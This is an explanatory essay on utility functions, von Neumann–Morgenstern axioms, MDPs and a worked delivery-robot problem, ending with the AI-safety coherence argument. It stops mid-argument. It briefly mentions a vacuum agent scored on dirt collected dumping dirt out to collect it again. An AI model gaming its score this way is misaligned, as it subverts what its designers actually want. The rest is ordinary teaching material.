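# Utility functions and AI goals: how reward learning, planning and supervised training differ

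## Agents, outcomes and a worked decision problem

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe choice under uncertainty. They calculate an option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit Frank Ramsey (1931) and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1947) with formalizing the idea. Early artificial intelligence research mostly used a simpler rule, which Russell and Subramanian trace to John McCarthy (1958), that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals.

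An AI system's goal, its utility function and the reward used to train it can differ, though discussions of AI often treat them as the same thing. How they differ depends largely on whether the system's developers trained it on reward, gave it a model of the world to plan with, or trained it on examples. This section introduces the terms needed to explain these differences and applies them to a small decision problem.

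### Agents and their environments

AI textbooks broadly define an agent as a system that receives observations and selects actions that affect its environment. A robot with cameras and wheels is an agent, and so is a chess program, whose environment is the board and the opponent. The definition is very loose. Russell and Norvig note in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, that even a pocket calculator could be described as an agent that observes "2 + 2 =" and chooses to display "4", but that this would not help anyone understand calculators. They intend the term as a tool for analysing systems, for use where it helps.

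A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action (or the probability of each action) in each situation. In principle, one could write any policy as a table that lists an action for every possible history of observations. For most agents the table would be far too long, so the machine runs a program that computes each entry when it is needed. Russell and Norvig call the table the agent function and distinguish it from the program. The distinction matters here because very different programs can produce the same table. A list of stored answers, a neural network and a planner that computes everything afresh might all choose the same action in every situation.

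An outcome is whatever the utility function scores. It can be a final state, such as a parcel on a desk, or the whole history that led to that state. In planning, a model is a predictor of what will follow each action.

For chains of choices the usual formal frame is the Markov decision process, or MDP. As Poole and Mackworth set it out in *Decision Processes*, a section of their textbook, an MDP has four parts:

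- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the immediate reward to expect from that step.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state, the past holds no further information about the future (Poole and Mackworth, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.3*). Whether this is true depends on what the state includes. If a robot's state is only its location, the state leaves out relevant history, such as having tried a door and found it locked. Adding that information to the state makes the assumption hold. When the assumption holds, a policy only has to depend on the current state.

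The return is the sum of the rewards over time. Later rewards often count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. A value function estimates the expected return from a state, written V(s), or from taking a particular action in that state, written Q(s, a).

### Names for what a system optimises

Utility, reward, loss, fitness and evaluation are all numbers that some procedure tends to raise or lower, and people easily confuse them. It helps to ask what each number is assigned to and who or what uses it.

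| Name | What it scores | Who or what uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | an outcome: a final state or a whole history | the designer who compares designs; in some systems also the agent's own decision procedure |
| Reward | one step of interaction | a learning algorithm during training, or a planner that adds up predicted rewards |
| Loss | an error, such as the mismatch between a network's output and a label | the training algorithm, which adjusts the network to shrink it |
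| Fitness | a whole candidate program, after a trial | the selection step of an evolutionary algorithm, which lets high scorers leave more descendants |
| Evaluation | an unfinished situation, such as a chess position in mid-game | a search procedure that has no time to play the position out |

Chess shows why these distinctions matter. A typical chess program expands a tree of possible moves, evaluates the positions at the tips, and carries those evaluations back to the root to find the best move. The utility function is simple (win, draw or loss), and the designer can specify it exactly. The evaluations are guesses about how the game will go from each position. If those guesses are bad, the program plays badly, and changing the utility function wouldn't fix that.

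Reward and utility are more closely related to each other than either is to loss. Poole and Mackworth introduce rewards as a way to spread utility through time, because a process that never stops has no final state to score. Loss need not concern the world at all. A network can have a low loss on its training labels regardless of what happens after someone connects it to a motor. A trained network also does not have to compute the loss again.

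### Explicit and implicit goals

The simplest agent in Poole and Mackworth's *Agents Situated in Environments* is a thermostat. *Agent Design Space*, another section of the same book, gives its entire policy, which is to turn the heater on if the room is cold, turn it off if the room is hot, and leave it as it is if the room is comfortable. No part of the device predicts what heating will do or compares a warm room with a cold one. Poole and Mackworth still regard it as having preferences embedded in its rules, and add that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. This is an implicit goal, meaning one that people attribute to a system because its behaviour or training fits that goal, although no component representing the goal was written into the system.

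A route finder is different. Its memory holds a map and a destination, and its program searches the map for a sequence of roads that ends at the destination. Change the destination and the same program produces another route. The destination is an explicit goal, a component that the decision procedure consults. (The border is not perfectly sharp. A thermostat with a dial stores a target temperature and compares the room with it, so a piece of the goal is written in, even though the device does no planning with it.)

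A bare goal of this kind is pass or fail, so a route that wanders through two neighbouring countries passes just as well as the direct one. A utility-based route finder instead scores every route, by travel time for instance, and takes the best. Poole and Mackworth mention that Google Maps, when they wrote, assumed that all users want to minimise travel time, and that it could in principle also consider a user's taste for varied views or wish to keep away from where a relative lives. Scores are also hard to avoid under uncertainty. If no route is certain to arrive, the program must weigh an excellent result with a low probability against a mediocre one with a high probability, and the goal "reach the destination" provides no way to do this.

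In Russell and Subramanian's account, a utility function can be used to evaluate any agent, not only the utility-based machine. They define a utility function U on state histories, so that every complete course of events gets a number. They define an agent's value as the utility of the history it brings about, averaged over the environments the designer thinks likely. They describe the function as ["external to the agent and its environment"]. It defines the problem the designer has to solve, and an agent may contain an explicit representation of it but doesn't have to.

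Russell and Subramanian have a practical reason for this. Computing expected utilities takes time, and in most real environments the next observation arrives before the calculation is finished. So they look for the best program that a given machine can run, which they call bounded-optimal, and that program may well not calculate expected utilities at all. In their example, a mail sorter must send each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives, and its designer wants accuracy, few rejects and no jams. Suppose the time limit is fixed and known, and the machine can choose from a stock of decision procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. They prove that the best program is then the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. That procedure could be a neural network that turns an image of an address into a bin number and contains no representation of accuracy,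 rejects or jams.

Russell and Norvig's toy vacuum cleaner is a simpler example of the same point. It works in a world of two squares, sucking up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moving to the other square. If the designer awards one point per clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean, no agent has a higher expected score. If the designer also subtracts a point for every move, the same program does poorly, because it keeps moving between two clean squares until time runs out.

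Designers can also choose the wrong score. A rational agent scored on how much dirt it collects could clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Russell and Norvig advise designers to score what they want in the environment, here a clean floor, rather than how they think the agent should behave.

### The delivery problem

A robot has to carry a fragile parcel across a building. The person who built it assigns these utilities:

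- early: 1
- on time: 0.9
- late: 0.6
- very late: 0.1
- parcel broken: 0

At the start the robot can go the long way, which always gets it there late, or try a short cut through a door. With probability 0.8 the door is open and leads to a hall; otherwise the robot has to turn back and arrives very late. In the hall it can walk or run. Walking gets it there on time. Running gets it there early with probability 0.5; otherwise it drops the parcel and breaks it.

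Poole and Mackworth work through a similar problem in *One-Off Decisions*, where a delivery robot chooses between a short and a long way and decides whether to wear protective pads. The chance of an accident is 0.2 on the short way and 0.01 on the long one. With their utilities, on a scale from 0 to 100, the best plan is to take the short way with pads, which has an expected utility of 83, compared with 80.6 without them. On the long way, pads lower the expected utility from 79.2 to 74.55. That robot makes both choices before it observes anything, so it is enough to calculate these four expected utilities. In the delivery problem, the robot makes its second choice only after finding the door open, and the neat way to solve it is to start with the last choice and work backwards.

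In the hall, walking is worth Q(hall, walk) = 0.9 and running is worth Q(hall, run) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The robot should walk, so being in the hall is worth V(hall) = 0.9.

Now go back to the start, with the hall replaced by its value:

- short cut: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- long way: 0.6

The best policy is to take the short cut and, if the door is open, walk. Its expected utility is 0.74, although no single trip scores 0.74 because the robot arrives either on time or very late.

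The order of the calculation matters because the short cut's value depends on what the robot will do later. A robot that always runs in halls would get only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 from the short cut, so it should go the long way. The answer also holds if the probabilities change somewhat. If the robot walks in the hall, the short cut is better than the long way as long as the door is open more than 62.5% of the time. Running would be better than walking only if the risk of breakage fell below 10%.

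The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the ranking stays the same but "on time" is set to 0.4 and "late" to 0.3, running (0.5) beats walking (0.4). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a theorem about where such numbers could come from and what conditions a set of preferences must meet for the numbers to exist.

The delivery problem is also a small MDP whose states are the start, the hall and the five endings. If every reward is zero except the last, which equals the utility of the ending, and there is no discounting, then the return of a trip equals its utility. Value iteration, a standard way of solving MDPs, is based on the same idea of working backwards from the end. When a process has no end, value iteration starts from arbitrary guesses of the values and repeats the backward step until they settle.

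An engineer could build two robots for this problem. One stores the probabilities and utilities and does the sums above before each trip. The other stores only the resulting decisions, in two lines, "at the start, short cut" and "in the hall, walk". An observer watching their deliveries could not tell them apart. Suppose the customer becomes more patient, so that the utility of "late" rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The engineer edits one number in the first robot, which then switches to the long way because 0.8 is greater than 0.74. The second robot has no such number, so it keeps taking the short cut until somebody solves the problem again and rewrites its two lines. The first robot's goal is explicit and the second's is implicit, although the same utility function defined the problem for both.

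Here the solution took a few lines of arithmetic, because the problem is tiny and all the probabilities are known. There are three main ways to get a machine to act well when that is not so:

- Reward maximisation lets the robot make many trips, gives it a reward according to how each one ends, and adjusts its policy or its value estimates by trial and error so that the return rises.
- Predictive planning uses a model to work out what would follow each action and picks the action with the best predicted result, as the sums above did exactly and as Monte Carlo tree search does by repeated simulation when the tree of possible futures is too large to go through.
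- Supervised guidance trains the robot to reproduce labels from an expert or an oracle, such as "short cut" for the start and "walk" for the hall.

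## What a utility function is and what it requires

The builder of the delivery robot gave "late" a utility of 0.6, and the best route depended on that number. Suppose the builder got it from the client who receives the parcels. Asking the client "How much utility does a late parcel have?" would not have helped, because the client has no unit to answer in. In an example from the textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory*, nobody can say how many units of happiness a banana would bring, but people can say whether they would rather have a banana or an apple. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such comparisons are enough to determine the numbers, as long as they also cover gambles and fit together in certain ways.

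### The four axioms and the theorem

In this theory a lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. Running in the hall is a lottery, with a 50% chance of "early" and a 50% chance of "broken". A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize, and a prize may itself be another lottery. Write A ⪰ B if the client likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B if the client is indifferent between them. The theorem has four axioms:

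- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ⪰ B or B ⪰ A, or both. Offered a late parcel or the running gamble, the client prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C. A client who prefers "on time" to "late" and "late" to "very late" also prefers "on time" to "very late".
- Independence: A ⪰ B if and only if a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. The client prefers "on time" to "late". If there is now a 20% chance that the parcel will be very late in either case, the client still prefers an 80% chance of "on time" to an 80% chance of "late".
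- Continuity: if A ⪰ B ⪰ C, then some probability p makes the client indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. For some chance of "early" against "broken", the gamble is exactly as good as "late".

The theorem, in the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that one can build from them. A person's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that

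A ⪰ B exactly when Σ pᵢu(oᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(oᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome oᵢ under A and B. The two sums are the expected utilities. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

Most versions also build a fifth assumption into the mathematics, that a gamble whose prizes are gambles is the same as the one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, calls this the principle of compound lotteries and warns that people may be unable or unwilling to treat the two as the same. Mongin also notes that the expected utility rule was familiar long before von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose contribution was to derive it from axioms in an appendix to the 1947 edition of their book. That appendix had no separate independence axiom, which later writers isolated.

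The probabilities are given as part of the problem, so nobody had to ask the client how likely the door was to be open. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a more general theorem in which a person's preferences determine both their utilities and the probabilities that represent their beliefs.

### Why it holds

In the delivery problem, the proof starts with gambles between the best outcome, "early", and the worst, "broken". The client prefers the gamble with the higher chance of "early". This follows from independence. Gambles with a 70% and a 60% chance of "early" differ only in a 10% slice of probability, where the first gives "early" and the second gives "broken".

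By continuity, each of the other outcomes is exactly as good as one of these gambles. For this client, "on time" is as good as a 90% chance of "early", "late" as a 60% chance and "very late" as a 10% chance. The client always prefers a higher chance of "early" to a lower one, so only one percentage can match each outcome, and that percentage is the outcome's utility.

Suppose the plan is to try the short cut and walk in the hall, which gives "on time" with probability 0.8 and "very late" with probability 0.2. Independence lets us replace each of these endings with its matching gamble without changing how much the client likes the plan. Poole and Mackworth derive this substitution rule from independence, which they call substitutability, in *Preferences and Utility*, a section of their textbook. After the substitution, the only possible endings are "early" and "broken", and the chance of "early"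 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

So the client is indifferent between this plan and a single gamble with a 74% chance of "early" and a 26% chance of "broken". The long way is as good as a 60% gamble. By transitivity, the client prefers the short cut. The same procedure turns any lottery into a gamble between "early" and "broken", and the chance of "early" in that gamble is always Σ pᵢu(oᵢ). On this scale, then, an expected utility of 0.74 is literally a probability. (The converse is easier to prove. Anyone who ranks lotteries by a weighted average of fixed numbers satisfies the axioms automatically. Independence, for example, holds because the shared term cancels.)

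### Measuring a utility

The proof also gives a way to measure utility, which decision analysts call the standard gamble. The builder offers the client a choice between a parcel that will certainly be late and a gamble between "early" and "broken", and varies the odds. The client takes the gamble at a 90% chance of "early" and the late parcel at a 30% chance. Poole and Mackworth prove that a single threshold lies between such answers. The person prefers the sure thing below it and the gamble above it. This client is indifferent at a 60% chance of "early" and a 40% chance of "broken". With "early" set to 1 and "broken" to 0, the utility of "late" must be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The more patient customer, whose figure for "late" was 0.8, would need at least an 80% chance of an early parcel to give up a certain late one.

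Health economists use a utility measure called the quality-adjusted life year. As Poole and Mackworth describe it, the measure gives a year of healthy life a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and uses lotteries to assess states of health in between. Ten years in a condition with a utility of 0.7 then count as seven healthy years, and many countries compare treatments by their cost per adjusted year. The method measures the preferences of the people who answer, which can be a problem. For example, most sighted people would put a low value on a year of blindness because they imagine having to relearn how to live, and using their answers implies that blind people's lives are worth less.

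### What the numbers mean

Setting "early" to 1 and "broken" to 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 50 and add 10, the client's table becomes 60, 55, 40, 15 and 10. The short cut is now worth 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 15 = 47 and the long way 40, so the robot chooses as before. The same is true of any positive affine transformation, u′ = au + b with a positive. Because the probabilities add up to 1, every expected utility changes from EU to a·EU + b, so the order of the lotteries stays the same.

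A ranking of outcomes, or ordinal utility, is enough to determine choices between outcomes that are certain, but not choices between gambles. For example, lowering "on time" to 0.4 made running better than walking, although the ranking of the outcomes stayed the same.

Ratios of utilities are therefore meaningless, because they depend on the scale. "On time" looks nine times as good as "very late" on the first scale (0.9 against 0.1) but less than four times as good on the second (55 against 15). Ratios of differences stay the same. The gap between "on time" and "late" is 0.6 times the gap between "late" and "very late" on both scales. The builder also can't compare two clients' numbers without further assumptions, since both may give "late" a utility of 0.6 even though one is desperate for the parcel and the other hardly cares.

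A pass/fail goal is a utility function with only two values. If every unbroken delivery scores 1 and a broken one scores 0, expected utility is the probability of success. The long way and the short cut with walking both score 1, because neither breaks the parcel, so a robot with this goal has no reason to prefer either. If "success" means arriving on time or better, the short cut scores 0.8 and the long way 0. The client's five-valued function contains more information than either goal.

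Utility in this sense also differs from pleasure, since the client may want the parcel to arrive early for somebody else's sake and get no enjoyment from it. Sources disagree about how far u measures strength of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats differences in utility as indicating how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. According to Mongin, the French economist Maurice Allais asked people whether their preference for inheriting 10 million over nothing was stronger than their preference for inheriting 150 million over 10 million. Allais thought that answers like these measured strength of preference and that the u in von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula did not.

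Money is easier to separate from utility, because the standard gamble works on it too. Suppose someone is indifferent between £400 for certain and a 60% chance of £1,000 (otherwise nothing). If £0 has a utility of 0 and £1,000 has a utility of 1, then £400 has a utility of 0.6. This person will choose £400 for certain over a coin flip for £1,000, although the coin flip pays £500 on average. Such caution is compatible with all four axioms, and the theorem doesn't specify how the utility of money should rise with the amount.

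### What counts as an outcome

The theorem takes a set of outcomes as given. Whoever applies it has to choose what that set contains, and the choice limits which preferences the utility function can express.

The five endings of the delivery problem are final states. Suppose the client would also rather the robot didn't startle people by running past them. Two trips can end with the same parcel on the same desk at the same moment, one with running and one without, and a function on final states has to score them equally. A function on histories can tell them apart. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take this wider domain. They define a history as a finite sequence of observations and actions, and they state the axioms for preferences over probability distributions on such histories. (Expressing the resulting utility as a sum of step-by-step rewards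 takes a further axiom.)

Even a utility function on histories can't express a client's preference about what the robot would have done in situations that never arose. Suppose two policies both take the long way, but one would walk if it ever found itself in the hall and the other would run. Neither ever enters the hall, so they produce the same histories, and no utility function on histories can favour the one that would walk.

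A utility function must also specify whose observations the history contains. Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals defined on what the agent observes from goals defined on what its designer observes, which may be more. For example, "maximise the probability of an intact delivery" is incomplete until it specifies whose observations count. If a vase cracks inside an undamaged box and the robot's cameras and scales don't detect it, a utility function on the robot's observations gives the delivery the highest score, even though the client will find the crack on opening the box.

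### Completeness and transitivity under test

Poole and Mackworth advise readers who dislike the consequences of the axioms to work out which axiom they would give up. Some axioms are serious candidates, and giving up each one affects the utility function differently.

The usual defence of completeness is practical. Poole and Mackworth (2023) write in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.1* that "Agents have to act, so they must have preferences". *Axioms of rationality*, a section of a textbook on robot planning, explains the axiom as "You must be able to make up your mind." If a preference is just a disposition to choose, this argument works, because an agent forced to choose always picks something. It is less convincing if a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two more people learning to read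 with two more people living to sixty. A person might have to fund one or the other without judging either one better or the two equally good. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them, because a small bonus added to one option would break a tie but may well leave incomparable options incomparable.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume completeness. He thought that completeness, like some of the other axioms, describes real life inaccurately, and that unlike them it is hard to accept even as an ideal. His 1964 correction reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated but holds with, for example, a stronger continuity assumption. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later showed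 that preferences satisfying the other standard axioms correspond to a set of utility functions. The person prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set agrees.

Suppose the delivery client can't decide whether "late" deserves a utility of 0.6 or 0.8. The short cut with walking is worth 0.74 either way, since it never ends in "late", while the long way is worth 0.6 or 0.8. The two resulting utility functions rank the routes differently, so the client has no preference between the routes. Walking in the hall is still better than running under both functions. Much of the original advice therefore still holds, but the robot needs an extra rule for choosing a route. One such rule picks the plan whose lowest expected utility is highest, which is the short cut (0.74 against 0.6). The Stanford Encyclopedia says this rule is arguably much too cautious, because it ignores everything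 except the worst case.

Completeness therefore seems hard to justify as a requirement on people's judgements, but easier to justify for a finished machine. A builder can give the robot a single number for "late", but should not assume that the client had that number in mind all along.

Transitivity is harder to give up. Its best-known defence is the money pump, in which a trader offers someone with circular preferences a series of swaps, each of which they accept, and leaves them where they started but poorer. The philosopher John Broome argues instead that transitivity is part of what "better" means. Larry Temkin and others disagree, arguing that what matters in a comparison can depend on which two options are compared. What matters might be speed between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C, so the three verdicts may not be transitive. Broome replies that if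 the comparison changes how good a car is, the description of the car should include that fact. The circle then disappears, because the "A" compared with B and the "A" compared with C are different options.

### The Allais choices

An appealing argument for independence is that only one branch of a lottery will happen, so if two plans lead to the same result when the door is locked, that result is no reason to prefer either plan. The last section relied on this when it worked out what to do in the hall without considering what would have happened at a locked door. If the client's preference between walking and running depended on the branch that didn't occur, working backwards could give the wrong plan.

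Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, attacked the expected utility rule with a pair of choices. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of old French francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because they will probably win nothing anyway and D's prize is much bigger. No utility function produces both choices. Preferring A to B requires

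u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

which simplifies to 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring D to C requires exactly the opposite inequality. The table shows where the conflict comes from. A and B agree on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. Cover the last column and the two choices are identical, so by independence they should have the same answer.

Mongin reviews five experiments on choices of this kind, published between 1968 and 1979. In the one by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who picked their amounts carefully to bring out the effect, 61% of subjects violated expected utility. In the others, 27% to 42% did. The samples were small, between 19 and 72 people, but most violators erred in the same direction, which random mistakes would not explain. The results don't strictly show that independence is the assumption at fault, because subjects might instead be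 rejecting the principle of compound lotteries.

Allais's main claim was that a prudent and perfectly rational person could choose A and D. His opponents at a 1952 conference in Paris had largely conceded that real people break the rule. Paul Samuelson, who defended the axioms there, called the hypothesis "rather insignificant" as an explanation of how real people behave. The evidence on Allais's claim is thinner than the evidence that people break the rule. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked their 19 subjects to mark general rules of choice from 0 to 10, and on average the subjects gave a rule of preferring certainty higher marks than rules based on expected utility. But they gave fairly high marks to nearly everything, and even the ten whose choices fitted expected utility marked its rules lower, so it is difficult to treat the marks as the reasons for the choices.

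There are two main ways to accommodate someone who chooses A and D after careful thought. Broome changes the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune involves regret or a risk that winning nothing in D does not, so the two ways of winning nothing are different outcomes and independence no longer links the choices. This raises the question of domain again, because a sufficiently fine description of the outcomes could make any pattern of choice fit the axiom. Lara Buchak keeps the outcomes and weakens the axiom. In her theory, a separate risk function represents how willing a person is to trade a chance of something good for a risk of something bad, so an outcome's contribution depends on the other outcomes in the lottery.

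The opposing sides also argue about choices made in stages. Defenders of expected utility have shown that independence is equivalent to a set of principles about planning over time, and they argue that those principles are sound. The economist Mark Machina argues that not all of them are, and uses the Allais choices to illustrate why. The equivalence alone doesn't settle the dispute, because anyone who finds A and D reasonable has grounds to reject at least one of the planning principles.

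An engineer's specification can violate independence even when human psychology plays no part. Suppose the client wants the best chance of an early delivery with at most a 10% chance of breakage, and ranks every plan within that limit above every plan outside it. A certain late delivery then beats the running example's gamble, which has a 50% chance of "early" and a 50% chance of "broken". Now give each option only a 20% chance of applying, with "late" otherwise. The first option is still a certain late delivery, but the second now has a 10% chance of "early" and a 10% chance of "broken", so it is within the limit and wins. Mixing both options with the same 80% chance of "late" has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that instructions to maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within bounds can violate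 both independence and continuity. Such instructions are common and easy to understand, but no utility function on the outcomes represents them.

### Absolute priorities

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is acceptable. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. The standard reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries some risk of death. Poole and Mackworth give the example of paying to make schools safe against earthquakes. Many officials are reluctant to weigh money against children's lives, but those who avoid an explicit trade-off tend to undervalue the lives.

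A client might insist that not breaking the parcel comes first and speed matters only between plans with an equal chance of breakage. This ordering is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. It violates continuity because no gamble between "early" and "broken" is exactly as good as "late". The client prefers a certain "early" to "late", but prefers "late" to any gamble with even a tiny chance of "broken". Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that without continuity the theorem still gives utilities, but they are lists of numbers instead of single numbers. One compares the first entries, then the second if the first are equal, and so on, as in alphabetical order.

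Some philosophers defend orderings of this kind as a precise form of the precautionary principle for catastrophic risks. But almost every real action carries some risk, so a robot that followed the client's rule literally would take a ten-hour detour to cut the chance of breakage from two in a billion to one in a billion. Speed would almost never affect its choice, because exact ties in risk are rare. Orri Stefánsson makes the related criticism that such theories are hypersensitive to trivial differences in value, though their defenders have replied.

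A builder who wants to stay within the four axioms can give breakage a very low utility instead of an infinitely negative one. If "broken" is set to −1,000 and the other utilities are unchanged, the robot would choose a chance of early delivery over a guaranteed late one only if the risk of breakage were below about 1 in 2,500. The client may be uncomfortable naming an acceptable risk, but any robot that acts under uncertainty and satisfies continuity will have such a threshold, even if nobody chose it.

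## When it means something to say that an agent has a utility function

The builder of the delivery robot could ask the client about their preferences. With a machine there may be nobody to ask, only a program to read or movements to watch. People who say that a robot "has a utility function" may mean any of three things:

- The designer scores the robot by U.
- The robot contains U and consults it when it chooses.
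- An observer can describe the robot's choices as maximising U.

A designer can use the same utility function to score both good and bad robots. The function that gives the best delivery policy 0.74 also gives 0.42 to a robot that takes the short cut and runs in the hall. So if we know only the designer's utility function, we can infer little about what the robot will do and nothing about what its program contains.

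The function inside a robot can also differ from the one an observer attributes to it. Suppose the robot that does the sums before each trip has the wrong probability in its memory, 50%, for the door being open. It values the short cut at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and goes the long way. An observer who knows that the door is open 80% of the time, and assumes that the robot has the right figure, will conclude that "late" has a utility of at least 0.74, although the utility stored in the robot's memory is 0.6.

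An observer can fit a price or a utility to someone who has never thought in numbers. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2017 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hospital administrator called Robert who has $100 million and a long list of ways to save lives, and cares only about how many he saves. If no rearrangement of the money would save more lives, Robert must behave as if he put a consistent price on a life (ignoring options too large for his budget). Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, refuses every option above $600,000 and has none in between. Then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well, and he may never have thought of either figure.

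### The coherence argument

Some AI safety researchers have argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as expected utility maximisers, whatever design they started from. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility, for example because its preferences run in a circle, can be led into a certain loss.
2. Capable agents avoid certain losses.
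3. So capable agents act as expected utility maximisers.
4. So capable agents pursue goals, in the ordinary sense of steering the world towards some result.

In Yudkowsky's version of the money pump, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. They then accept a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, which leaves them with the slice they started with and one penny less. The swaps were a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy, in this case keeping the first slice, does strictly better.

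Inconsistent prices have the same effect, even without an explicit circle. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with. No single exchange rate explains all her trades, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests that competition may favour AI systems that avoid such losses, by selecting against agents with inconsistencies that others can exploit. Over time, this would favour agents that can be described as maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them that way. But consistency takes computation. The classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, enough to maximise expected utility over an exponentially large set of possible histories,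 and the survey considers this a serious drawback. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that maximising expected utility isn't always the rational use of limited resources. A system might sensibly accept a small inconsistency if finding it would take more resources than fixing it would save.

Yudkowsky allows for this, and argues that a very capable machine could still look coherent to people because they couldn't spot its remaining mistakes. His argument is about what observers can see, so it gives them a reason to model the machine as a utility maximiser but doesn't establish that it contains a utility function.

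### The gap at completeness

The pizza example shows that circular preferences can be expensive, but deriving expected utility takes all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents who violate these axioms are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's start from axioms about preferences, not losses. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

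If an agent names a price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps can drain its money, then its preferences provably contain no cycles. But naming a price for every swap already requires complete preferences, and the result establishes only an ordering and doesn't cover gambles.

Philosophers have also tried to defend completeness with a money pump. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats Johan Gustafsson's 2022 version as the most extensive. Gustafsson uses completeness in his arguments for the other three axioms, so if his argument for completeness fails, those arguments fail too.

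The delivery client who can't decide whether "late" is worth 0.6 or 0.8 has incomplete preferences. This client has no preference between the long way and the short cut, and a £1 refund on the long way is too small to change that. Suppose the delivery company offers the long way with the refund, then a swap to the short cut, then a swap to the long way without the refund. The client doesn't object to either swap, but making both means giving up the £1 refund and gaining nothing.

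But the client didn't have to accept the second swap. Thornley proposes a rule that such agents never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. The client turned down the long way with a refund, so the rule excludes the long way without one, and the client keeps the short cut. Following the rule doesn't go against any of the client's preferences, because the client didn't prefer the long way without a refund to the short cut.

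John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. They start with someone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function fits this person, since anchovy would need the same number as both pepperoni and mushroom. Thornley objects, in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, that Wentworth and Lorell consider only one decision rule, under which the agent refuses a swap if any of its utility functions ranks the new option lower. That rule does leave the client worse off if they hold the plain long way and could reach the refunded long way through the short cut, because it blocks the first swap and the client never gets the £1. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that other rules protect agents with incomplete preferences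 from dominated strategies.

Thornley's rule is guaranteed never to require a choice against the agent's own preferences only if the agent knows which offers are coming and can work backwards from the last. Real agents rarely know which offers are coming, although the same ignorance can also leave an agent with complete preferences worse off. The rule also makes choices depend on options that are no longer available, which some decision theorists regard as a defect, though a machine could easily keep a record of those options. The coherence argument gives a good reason to expect capable agents to avoid trading in circles at a loss, but a much weaker reason to expect them to have a preference or an exact tie between every pair of options.

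### Every policy maximises something

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argues that even if capable agents did turn out to be expected utility maximisers, this wouldn't show that they pursue goals, because every possible policy maximises some utility function.

Take any policy π that picks one action a after each history h, and define a reward by

R(h, a) = +1 if a = π(h), and −1 otherwise.

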